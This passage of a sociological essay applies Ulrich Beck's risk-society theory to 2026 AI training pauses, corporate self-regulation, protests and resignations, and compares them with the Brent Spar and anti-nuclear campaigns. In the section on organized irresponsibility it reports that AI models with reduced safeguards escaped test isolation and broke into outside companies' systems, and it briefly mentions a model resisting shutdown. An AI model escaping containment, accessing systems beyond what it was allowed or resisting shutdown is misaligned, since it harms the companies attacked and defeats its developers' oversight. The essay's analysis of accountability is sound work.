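OpenAI had announced a shorter list of restrictions on August 18, when it paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own safety framework calls "Critical".

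Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

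Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks. That is plausible, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. However, the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger by more than a postponement of two to three days would.

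### Whether voluntary restraint answers Beck

Both companies decided for themselves to stop and chose the conditions for starting again. Karpf (2026) objected to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, after Amodei had published a first essay calling for slower progress. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

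In Anthropic's defence, a company hardly needs a public mandate to refrain from building something. Nobody has a right to its next model, and the people who fear that model are safer while the pause lasts. The company does need legitimation to resume, because resuming exposes everyone else to the danger again. On this view, Beck's complaint applies more strongly to the resumptions on October 1 and in January than to the pauses on September 20 and in November.

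In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggested that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

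Some of this resembles the advance consent Beck described, in which future cures justify risks that nobody has voted on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it. But Amodei treats technology as something people can steer. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, which makes it harder for him to avoid the question of who should choose.

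A comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses a rough calculation to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The calculation assumes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If somebody will build it anyway, Anthropic halves the chance of disaster, from 40% to 20%, by staying in the race. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on Anthropic being the more careful developer, and Anthropic is not an impartial judge of that. A parliament might accept the same gamble, but its members would have to defend the remaining 20% risk to voters.

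Another commenter wondered whether the delay was really a pause, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage of work on them. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a deception. An employee probably would expose an outright lie, but a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule would be much harder to recognise, and outsiders would need to see the schedule to judge.

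Both companies now want governments to act. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. It would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development more generally. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to establish common rules for transparency and to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. These requests don't fit Beck's picture of an industry that treats its decisions as outside politics.

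Beck also discusses the complaint that organised interests prepare political decisions and leave politicians to defend them as their own. A recent AI proposal may fit this complaint. In September Amodei proposed that companies admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic adopted the idea, and according to Amodei a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The idea may well be good, and a legislature can amend or reject a company's proposal. It is more worrying if the legislature has no experts of its own who could have written an alternative.

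OpenAI is also drafting rules for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company cites aviation and nuclear power as models but admits that its own documents cannot yet be as rigorous. A nuclear operator, however, submits its safety case to a regulator that can refuse permission. If OpenAI writes the guidelines, prepares the documents and approves them, the procedure may well catch mistakes, but nobody outside the company has a say in the decision.

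Voluntary restraint can make people safer and still fit Beck's complaint, which was about who decides. A cautious company can drop its caution when its management or finances change. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a framework he wants legislators to impose on everyone.

### Organized irresponsibility

Beck uses the term "organized irresponsibility" for arrangements in which many actors contribute to a danger and none can be held to account. Each actor may follow the rules, and the rules themselves may prevent anyone from being responsible for the total danger, so the term does not imply that everyone involved is careless.

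In *From Industrial Society to the Risk Society* (1992), Beck described a lead crystal factory in Bavaria that covered a town with flecks of lead and arsenic. Residents could see the white dust coming out of its chimneys, yet the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. Three other glass factories nearby emitted the same pollutants, and this helped the defendants because the law required an individual culprit. Beck concluded that the more polluters there are, the less any of them has to fear.

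Several accidents in 2026 test the idea for AI. OpenAI acknowledges that during its security tests, models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised both its internal research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI had not told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of security tests and, as Beijing Business Today reports, at first disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems. An outside organisation was helping to run those tests, and the network was misconfigured. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

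The parties involved in such an accident can easily blame one another. The developer can blame the faulty network, and whoever set it up can reply that a well-behaved model would have detected that it was attacking a real company. Either might add that the victim's security was poor. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, which a developer can deny if it never told its model to attack anyone. The model may in some sense have attacked deliberately, but no court can punish it.

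OpenAI's policy proposals would spread the responsibility further by having governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and ordinary users to secure the systems they control. This is sensible, because well-defended systems are harder to break into. But if everyone has a duty to prevent an attack, the developer can more easily argue that somebody else neglected theirs.

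Still, responsibility is much clearer in these cases than in most pollution. When forests died in Germany, no one could trace the damage to one tree to a particular car or power station. In the AI incidents, the developers are known, contracts presumably record who had to do what, and computer logs can show what a model did and when. A victim could sue a named company for negligence. So the reply is largely right that Beck's term fits these AI accidents less well than it fits diffuse pollution.

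But the reply depends on disclosure. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models entered did not notice until Anthropic told them. The clearest evidence was in Anthropic's own records, and the public could name it as the responsible company because it had searched those records and admitted what had happened. A less scrupulous developer might never have looked. Punishing a company that confesses could also discourage the next one from searching, unless the law punishes concealment more severely.

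The European Commission may soon test whether naming a company is enough to hold it to account. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month, but some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the tests because the AI Act exempts research on models not yet on the market.

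Their argument has some force, since legislators wanted scientists to be able to experiment without filling in forms for a product that might never exist. But the same provision does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test that enters a real company's computers counts as such testing. The developers could answer that the Act means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that they had intended a simulation. The exemption would be harder to claim for any model that was already on sale when it was tested.

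If the lawyers are right, the result would be close to what Beck called organized irresponsibility. Everyone would know whose models broke in, but the main European law on AI would treat the break-ins as research, and victims would have to rely on ordinary lawsuits. If the Commission wins, the term will describe these incidents poorly.

The term fits the race between developers better than it fits the accidents. Each company can say that its competitors would carry on without it, and the AI Futures Project's estimate somewhat supports this. One company's contribution to the race can look as small as one chimney's to a dying forest, but together the companies determine how fast everyone has to prepare.

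## Campaigners, scientists and staff acting outside parliament

People with no seat on a company's board have tried to slow this race through open letters, demonstrations and resignations. Beck had high hopes for such subpolitics from below. Holzer and Sørensen explain in *Politik i det refleksive moderne* that he rejected the usual complaint about political apathy. Interest in parties and elections seemed to be falling almost everywhere, but Beck argued in 1993 that anyone who took this for a loss of interest in politics was looking in the wrong places.

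In *The Reinvention of Politics*, Beck classed many disputes about technology, the environment, the family and relations between men and women as subpolitics. In his article *World Risk Society as Cosmopolitan Society?* (1996), he called subpolitics direct politics because individuals take part in a particular decision themselves, sometimes without legal protection.

Beck also raised two doubts about subpolitics in *Izumitev političnega*, the Slovene translation of a chapter from the same book. He asked whether it stops at the central questions of power, such as military force, foreign policy, growth and unemployment, and whether it survives only as long as the political system supplies it with laws and money. Both doubts apply to AI, which governments increasingly treat as a source of military and economic strength.

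### The boycott over Brent Spar

Beck's main example came from the summer of 1995. Shell no longer needed the Brent Spar, a floating tank in which it had stored North Sea oil, and planned to sink it in the deep Atlantic. The company had followed the rules. According to Times Higher Education, the British government notified other European countries of the plan and issued a licence after none of them responded within the 60-day deadline.

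According to *Fantasy Themes and Rhetorical Visions in the Brent Spar Crisis* (1998), Greenpeace activists occupied the platform from April 30, and the campaign was at its height when North Sea environment ministers met in Denmark in early June. Drivers, especially in Germany, stopped buying Shell's petrol. They gave up almost nothing, since another station nearby sold much the same fuel, but IMD's *Brent Spar platform controversy (B)* records that Shell lost significant market share in Central Europe within weeks and faced protests from the highest political leaders. On June 20 the British prime minister, John Major, defended the plan in the House of Commons, and Shell abandoned it a few hours later.

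Governments had joined motorists and Greenpeace against a company and another government, and buying petrol had become a kind of vote, so Beck did not see this as a simple victory of the weak over the powerful. In *World at Risk*, he later observed that politicians suffer much more for failing to act against a danger than for overreacting to it. That may be why some of them joined in so readily.

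Greenpeace then admitted that it had overestimated the oil on board, by a factor of 100 according to European Voice (1995), and in September it apologised to Shell for flawed sampling. Drivers could not have checked the figure because they had no access to the tanks. However, Greenpeace published the estimate only in mid-June, when the boycott was already under way, so the error cannot explain the whole campaign.

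*Emotion, Science and Rationality* (Huxham and Sumner, 1999) gives a better explanation, based on interviews with eight leading figures in the dispute from Greenpeace, Shell and academic marine science. None of them, even at Greenpeace, thought the immediate damage from sinking this one platform was important. Most said the campaign was about precedent. A Shell interviewee expected about four such sinkings, not 400, but Shell wanted to keep the option open for up to 50 installations. The British government was also about to relax its guidelines. By 1998 the government had promised to dispose of all redundant steel rigs on land.

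Shell's science had faults too. The company based its inventory of the platform's contents on limited sampling and completed a full one only after giving up the plan. It also wrongly described the proposed site as poor in species.

Greenpeace used both a reasonable argument about precedent and a false claim about oil. A court could have tested the oil estimate before ruling, but Shell was losing customers every week and could hardly wait for a second measurement. European Voice reported in November that the company still favoured sinking the platform, but Shell never returned to the plan. Parliaments also act on false claims, although a government that wants to reverse a law has a procedure for doing so.

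Shell at first blamed poor communication and wanted to give the public a better understanding of its work. Huxham and Sumner tested whether scientific training would have made people more likely to side with Shell by giving 350 third-year students a short factual summary and a questionnaire. Science and arts students gave similar answers. Engineers leaned towards Shell, but there were only 24 in the sample. Every group would have trusted independent scientists most to make the decision, so the students objected less to expert judgement than to experts with a stake in the result.

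One of the Shell interviewees complained that Greenpeace was an "unelected pressure organisation". Greenpeace was unelected, but 71% of the British public thought Shell's plan was wrong, so it was hardly imposing a small minority's view. A more serious objection is that a boycott gives power only to people a company wants as customers. The Ogoni people in Nigeria had protested for years against pollution from Shell's oil production, and in November 1995 the military government hanged their leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. Beck later wrote that the poorest countries suffer most from global risks because they offer the "scarce resource of silence", and in Ogoniland the government enforced that silence.

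### Open letters

AI campaigners have no equivalent of the petrol boycott. Drivers could punish Shell by buying petrol elsewhere, but people who switch chatbots only move their money to another company competing to develop AI. Developers also earn much of their income from businesses. Campaigners have therefore tried mainly to persuade governments and the developers themselves.

The letter that Musk signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer paused. The letter objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", as Beck might have done, but it proposed that independent experts oversee the safety rules developers would write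 during the pause, and it gave citizens no role except through their governments.

Anyone could sign the letter online, and somebody added the name of Yann LeCun, who disagreed with it and had not signed. His name was worth forging because it carried more weight than an unknown citizen's.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, which had about a hundredth of the letter's eventual number of signatures. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, nevertheless consider it the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to the dangers of AI. The published list sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Their rank probably explains part of the success, though the word "extinction" must have helped. The statement also contained no specific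 demands, so company heads could sign it without stopping work and politicians could repeat it without proposing a law.

The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Frontier developers continued their work, and no government that hosts one has imposed the ban.

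Unlike the two earlier statements, this one would give the public something close to a veto. But somebody would still have to decide how many scientists make a consensus, and whether an opinion poll is enough to show public support. News reports of all three statements led with the famous names, and readers judge a signature by what they think the signatory knows.

### Protest groups

Most members of PauseAI have no such rank. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded the group in 2023. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. In June 2025 a few dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. They said Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without the safety information it had promised governments, and had published a proper report only weeks later. In August,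 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

This was a modest success for such a small protest. The group had chosen a charge that anyone could check against a calendar, without a theory of superintelligence. It had also worked through members of parliament, which fits Beck's suspicion that subpolitics depends on formal politics.

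Stop AI, a smaller American group, demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that lasted about a month. Anthropic continued its work. A hunger strike shows that the striker is sincere but adds no evidence that AI is dangerous.

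Residents who oppose data centres have more leverage than either group, because local officials usually have to approve the buildings. In 2025 the research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that developers had dropped or delayed amid local opposition. The residents typically worry about electricity bills, water and noise. Even if they have no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction, they may do more to slow it than people who fear that outcome.

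### Resignations

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

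By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Bengio went further on October 8. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit.

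People listened to Coxon and Robinson because of where they had worked. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to deliver a warning probably believes it, and may have seen things that outsiders have not. But outsiders cannot check what either of them saw, just as German drivers could not check how much oil was in the Brent Spar. Shell could eventually open the tanks and measure the oil, but a company's culture is harder to measure, and former staff may have to keep secret any documents that support their account.

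The law affects how much staff can say. Until May 2024 OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their shares, and it dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California has since passed a law protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. Beck doubted whether subpolitics could survive without legal support, and his doubt applies especially well to insiders, who risk being sued by their employer in a way that a citizen signing a petition does not.

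Nobody has shown that the resignations changed a company's decision. OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons for their pauses. Pressure from staff and the public may have contributed to Anthropic's later delay, but the order of events alone does not prove that.

Bengio's advice is attractive because a company that cannot recruit careful people will find it harder to present itself as careful. The main difficulty, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that if the people who care most about an organisation's faults leave first, those who remain are less likely to complain. If a frontier developer replaced ten departing safety researchers with ten who worried less, a dangerous result in an unreleased model could go unnoticed. Leaving works better if many people go together, or if those who go can tell a regulator what they know.

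Staff acting together have already overruled the board of a frontier developer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Employees have collective power because a company cannot run without them, but here they used it to defeat a board whose formal duty was to humanity and not to investors.

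### Why extinction warnings may fail to mobilize people

Rank and inside knowledge may count for so much partly because few ordinary citizens have joined in. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, accept that AI could cause extinction but argue that saying so is a poor way to build a movement.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people don't engage with warnings about superintelligent AI. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI that rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. They also engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and a takeover by superintelligent machines is hard to relate to. The researchers suggest that people already in AI safety are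 unusually able to hear about the prospect of their own deaths and act on it.

They take all three effects from research on other subjects, and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these effects explain reactions to AI. One of their own examples is also a problem for their argument. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilizing the public, and explain its success by living memories of bombed cities. Those memories would have made the danger easier to imagine, but they would not have made people more willing to think about death.

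Their other evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the statement of May 2023 but stayed very low, and Britain's AI Safety Summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. They then rose together with searches for "AI suicide". This suggests that Raine's death did more to raise public interest than the statement's famous signatories did, although people worried about extinction may have used other search terms.

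For a more direct test, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, just before the superintelligence statement appeared. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and so saw each message between three and four times on average. For each question, respondents picked the messages they found most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

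Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, it came last in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so it shows which themes they prefer but not how strongly any theme would move them. Even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. In the mental health theme, one poorly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for all three.

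Jobs, the winning theme, is also less promising than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, slightly more than the 57% in their own five-country survey who worry about its effect on jobs. But when people rank AI against war, climate change or unemployment, they put it low on the list, and politicians mostly respond to the issues at the top.

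The people most likely to act are also unrepresentative of the public. From that survey of about 10,000 people, Trippenbach and colleagues identify two groups for campaigners to approach. One is highly educated and joins protests much more often than average, and the other is fairly affluent, votes reliably and signs petitions. But people on lower incomes were more worried about AI in the same survey. A movement built on this advice could represent more citizens than an open letter by professors does and still leave out many of those with the most to fear.

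Campaigners, on this view, should start with jobs and children and steer the resulting pressure towards safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules could later help against catastrophic risks. Greenpeace similarly used a single platform to fight over what the whole industry could dump. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. An audit for harm to teenagers will not reveal whether an unreleased model resists shutdown unless someone adds that test. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots has also not agreed to a halt in AI development, so to be honest with that parent, campaigners whose main fear is extinction would have to say so.

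The surge of attention in autumn 2026 counts against the strongest version of the argument, because one former employee's warning about extinction could evidently interest a wide public. The Center for AI Safety is not a neutral source, having organised the 2023 extinction statement, but it is unlikely to have invented the surge.

By then, however, the public had concrete events to consider as well as warnings. AI models had broken into real companies' systems over the summer, and Coxon's resignation gave reporters a person and a conflict to write about. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect such events to make an abstract danger easier to take seriously. But attention had peaked before, in May 2023, and faded without producing a mass movement. Membership and donations at groups such as PauseAI would be better evidence of mobilization than headlines, and repeating the 2025 test with the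 same 18 messages would show whether extinction still ranks last.

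## How AI safety compares with the anti-nuclear movement

To build a mass movement, opponents of nuclear power had to learn some reactor engineering or find people who knew it. Beck thought modern protest generally depended on this kind of expertise. Conservation societies had existed since the start of industrialization, but they usually asked for something small, such as sparing a particular wood, and never lost their reputation for opposing progress. In Beck's account, their position improved when biologists, especially in the United States, began to describe the damage industry was doing to whole ecosystems. Protesters could then criticize industry in general, using the same kind of evidence as its defenders.

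Beck called this the scientization of protest, meaning that critics of science now need scientific arguments and instruments themselves. He saw a drawback, because what people protest about may now come from a laboratory rather than their own experience. Beck thought that knowing they depended on science made some of its opponents bitter and irrational. Science grows by answering its critics, because every complaint about a tolerable dose creates work for people who measure doses. Beck quotes the sociologist Peter Weingart, who described muesli eaters with natural-fibre bags as forerunners of a society that would apply science to nature more thoroughly than ever.

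### American critics and the cooling hearings

In the United States, official experts described a catastrophic reactor accident before protesters did. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Congress had asked for the study while preparing a law on accident compensation, which capped the total payout at $560 million, 8% of the estimated damage.

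Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969, and it soon took up reactor safety. Its members sometimes depended on leaks. According to the group's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Atomic Energy Commission did not release one of its accident studies until someone had passed it to the organization in 1973.

The group's main target was emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, other pumps have to flood the core before it melts. In January 1972 the AEC opened a public hearing on whether these systems would work. According to Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974), the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities were on one side. Sixty citizens'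 groups from around the country opposed them, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as their technical arm. AEC employees made up the board that heard the evidence, and the spoken testimony filled 20,000 pages.

Ford and Kendall belonged to the Union, so they had reason to stress the hearing's importance. They were probably right that no earlier hearing had let the public examine how the AEC made its safety policy. The immediate result was modest. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Critics also petitioned the AEC to shut down twenty licensed plants or reduce their power. It refused, and a federal court reviewed the refusal in an opinion by Judge Robinson (1975).

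### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its estimate

In the summer of 1972, during the hearing, the AEC commissioned a study to estimate the danger properly. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the results later that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400.

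Rasmussen's team could not estimate how often meltdowns happen by counting past ones, because American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without one. They borrowed a method from the Defense Department and NASA that uses event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, so they can estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it never has.

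If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails once in 100 attempts, a break followed by a cooling failure should happen once in 100,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such paths and combined the probabilities of those that ended in a melted core, which came to about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 of a meltdown each year.

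The team thought the most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. The team wrote in its summary that people outside the study should decide what risk was acceptable. The NRC was less reserved in its press release, calling the study "soundly based and impressive" and the risk very low.

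Multiplying probabilities in this way works only if the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, both should fail together once in 10,000. But if a single fault, such as a fire, also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a cable fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. The operators improvised with other pumps and saved the core.

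### The critics' review and the regulator's retreat

Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, reported the critics' reply to the draft. The critics concluded that the study seriously underestimated the hazards. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize, helped write the reply for the Union and the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The Union published a longer critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Congressman Morris Udall also wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the summary.

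In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, deliberately choosing people who disagreed about nuclear safety. One worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and another, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, was more sceptical. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They thought it treated common-cause failures inadequately and were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. The study also overstated the risk in some ways, such as by giving no credit for improvisation of the kind that saved Browns Ferry.

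The reviewers therefore could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the presenter asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure this, and Lewis agreed. The review's conclusion was weaker than the Union's 1974 claim, since it did not find that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen's team had calculated.

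In a footnote, von Hippel also questioned whether the method could ever justify high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. Two hundred reactor-years without a meltdown rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about one in 67 per reactor. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower, so confidence in it had to come from the calculation.

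In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall estimate as reliable, in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It told staff that any use of the study to compare nuclear power with other risks should mention how hard it is to trust risk estimates far lower than experience can confirm, which made the point in von Hippel's footnote official guidance within about four months. But the NRC also wanted its staff to use the method more widely, as the reviewers had recommended. That fits Beck's prediction that science expands by absorbing criticism.

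On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. According to a later history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as significant causes of a meltdown. The NRC had used the team's study to reassure the public, but in September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

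### The estimate against the accident record

American reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. At an estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown by then was only about 2%. But the total is now roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and no other commercial core has melted since. The same estimate gives about a 22% chance of at least one meltdown over that whole period, so one accident does not discredit it.

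Chernobyl is not evidence for or against the findings of Rasmussen's team, because the team studied only pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, the two water-cooled types in use in the United States. The Soviet reactor had a graphite core and a dangerous instability that American plants did not have.

Fukushima is harder to set aside, because the three reactors that melted down there in 2011 were boiling-water reactors of American design. Reactors of the two types have run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, so at a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 0.75. Four cores have melted, counting Three Mile Island. The chance of at least four independent meltdowns would be less than 1%. However, one tsunami cut off the power to all three Japanese reactors. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, the chance of at least two accidents is about 17%,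 so the record casts more doubt on the assumption of independence than on the estimate. An earthquake caused the tsunami, and the Lewis group had doubted the study's dismissal of earthquakes.

The study's estimates of accident costs were much less accurate. It put the chance of $1 billion of damage beyond the plant at about one in a million per reactor per year, or 1.5% over 15,000 reactor-years. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and storage of the resulting waste would cost about $120 billion, or some $27 billion in 1975 money. Even divided among three reactors, that is far more than $1 billion. Japan's land prices and compensation rules explain some of the difference, and later safety improvements complicate any comparison with a study of 1970s reactors. Still, critics had good reason to think the summary was too reassuring about consequences.

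### Wyhl, the Öko-Institut and Gorleben

West German opponents of nuclear power started with less access to reactor licensing than the Americans. A member of the country's Institute for Reactor Safety recalled in an article for the IAEA, the UN nuclear agency, that direct public influence on licensing was "wholly out of the question" in the early years. In February 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. Police removed them, but thousands of people returned within days and held the site for months. Many of the winegrowers worried as much about fog from the cooling towers as about radiation.

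Opponents also went to court. In recordings the Öko-Institut (2017) published for its fortieth anniversary, Rainer Beeretz, one of their lawyers, recalled that the judges prepared a hundred questions for experts, but his side had no experts the court would accept. Retired scientists and others working in their spare time offered to help, and some were very good, but they had no standing in the profession. Some younger helpers had not finished their degrees. Others came from America, including Robert Pollard, who had left nuclear work for reasons of conscience.

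The opponents still won at first. In 1977 the Freiburg court cancelled the building permit because the design had no protection against a burst reactor vessel. Rasmussen's team had judged such a burst so unlikely that it added nothing to the overall risk. A higher court reversed the ruling in 1982, but nobody built the plant.

Twenty-seven people founded the Öko-Institut in November 1977 so that citizens would have scientists of their own. The founders included lawyers, scientists, environmental activists and members of the Protestant church (Öko-Institut, 2017). Another institute, ifeu, grew out of a student group in Heidelberg that found errors in the official radiation calculations for Wyhl and clashed with its university over the report.

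The quality of the counter-expertise varied. In August 1979 the official reactor-safety organisation, GRS, published a summary of a German study modelled on Rasmussen's. A group in Bremen replied within weeks, but it dealt only with the summary and ended by condemning nuclear power altogether. Michael Sailer and Lothar Hahn took longer, and applied for government funding after the federal research minister remarked that he would fund critics if they ever applied. From 1980 the ministry paid the Öko-Institut to examine the "residual risk" that official studies set aside. The institute argued in a three-volume report that GRS had made some optimistic calculations and had left out terrorism, war and several common-cause failures.

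After Chernobyl, according to Sailer, the federal radiation commission wanted to allow much more radioactivity in milk because the accident had happened abroad. The institute calculated a lower limit and persuaded the state of Hesse to adopt it, so West Germany had two official definitions of safe milk. Worried employees at German nuclear plants also phoned the institute with their own readings.

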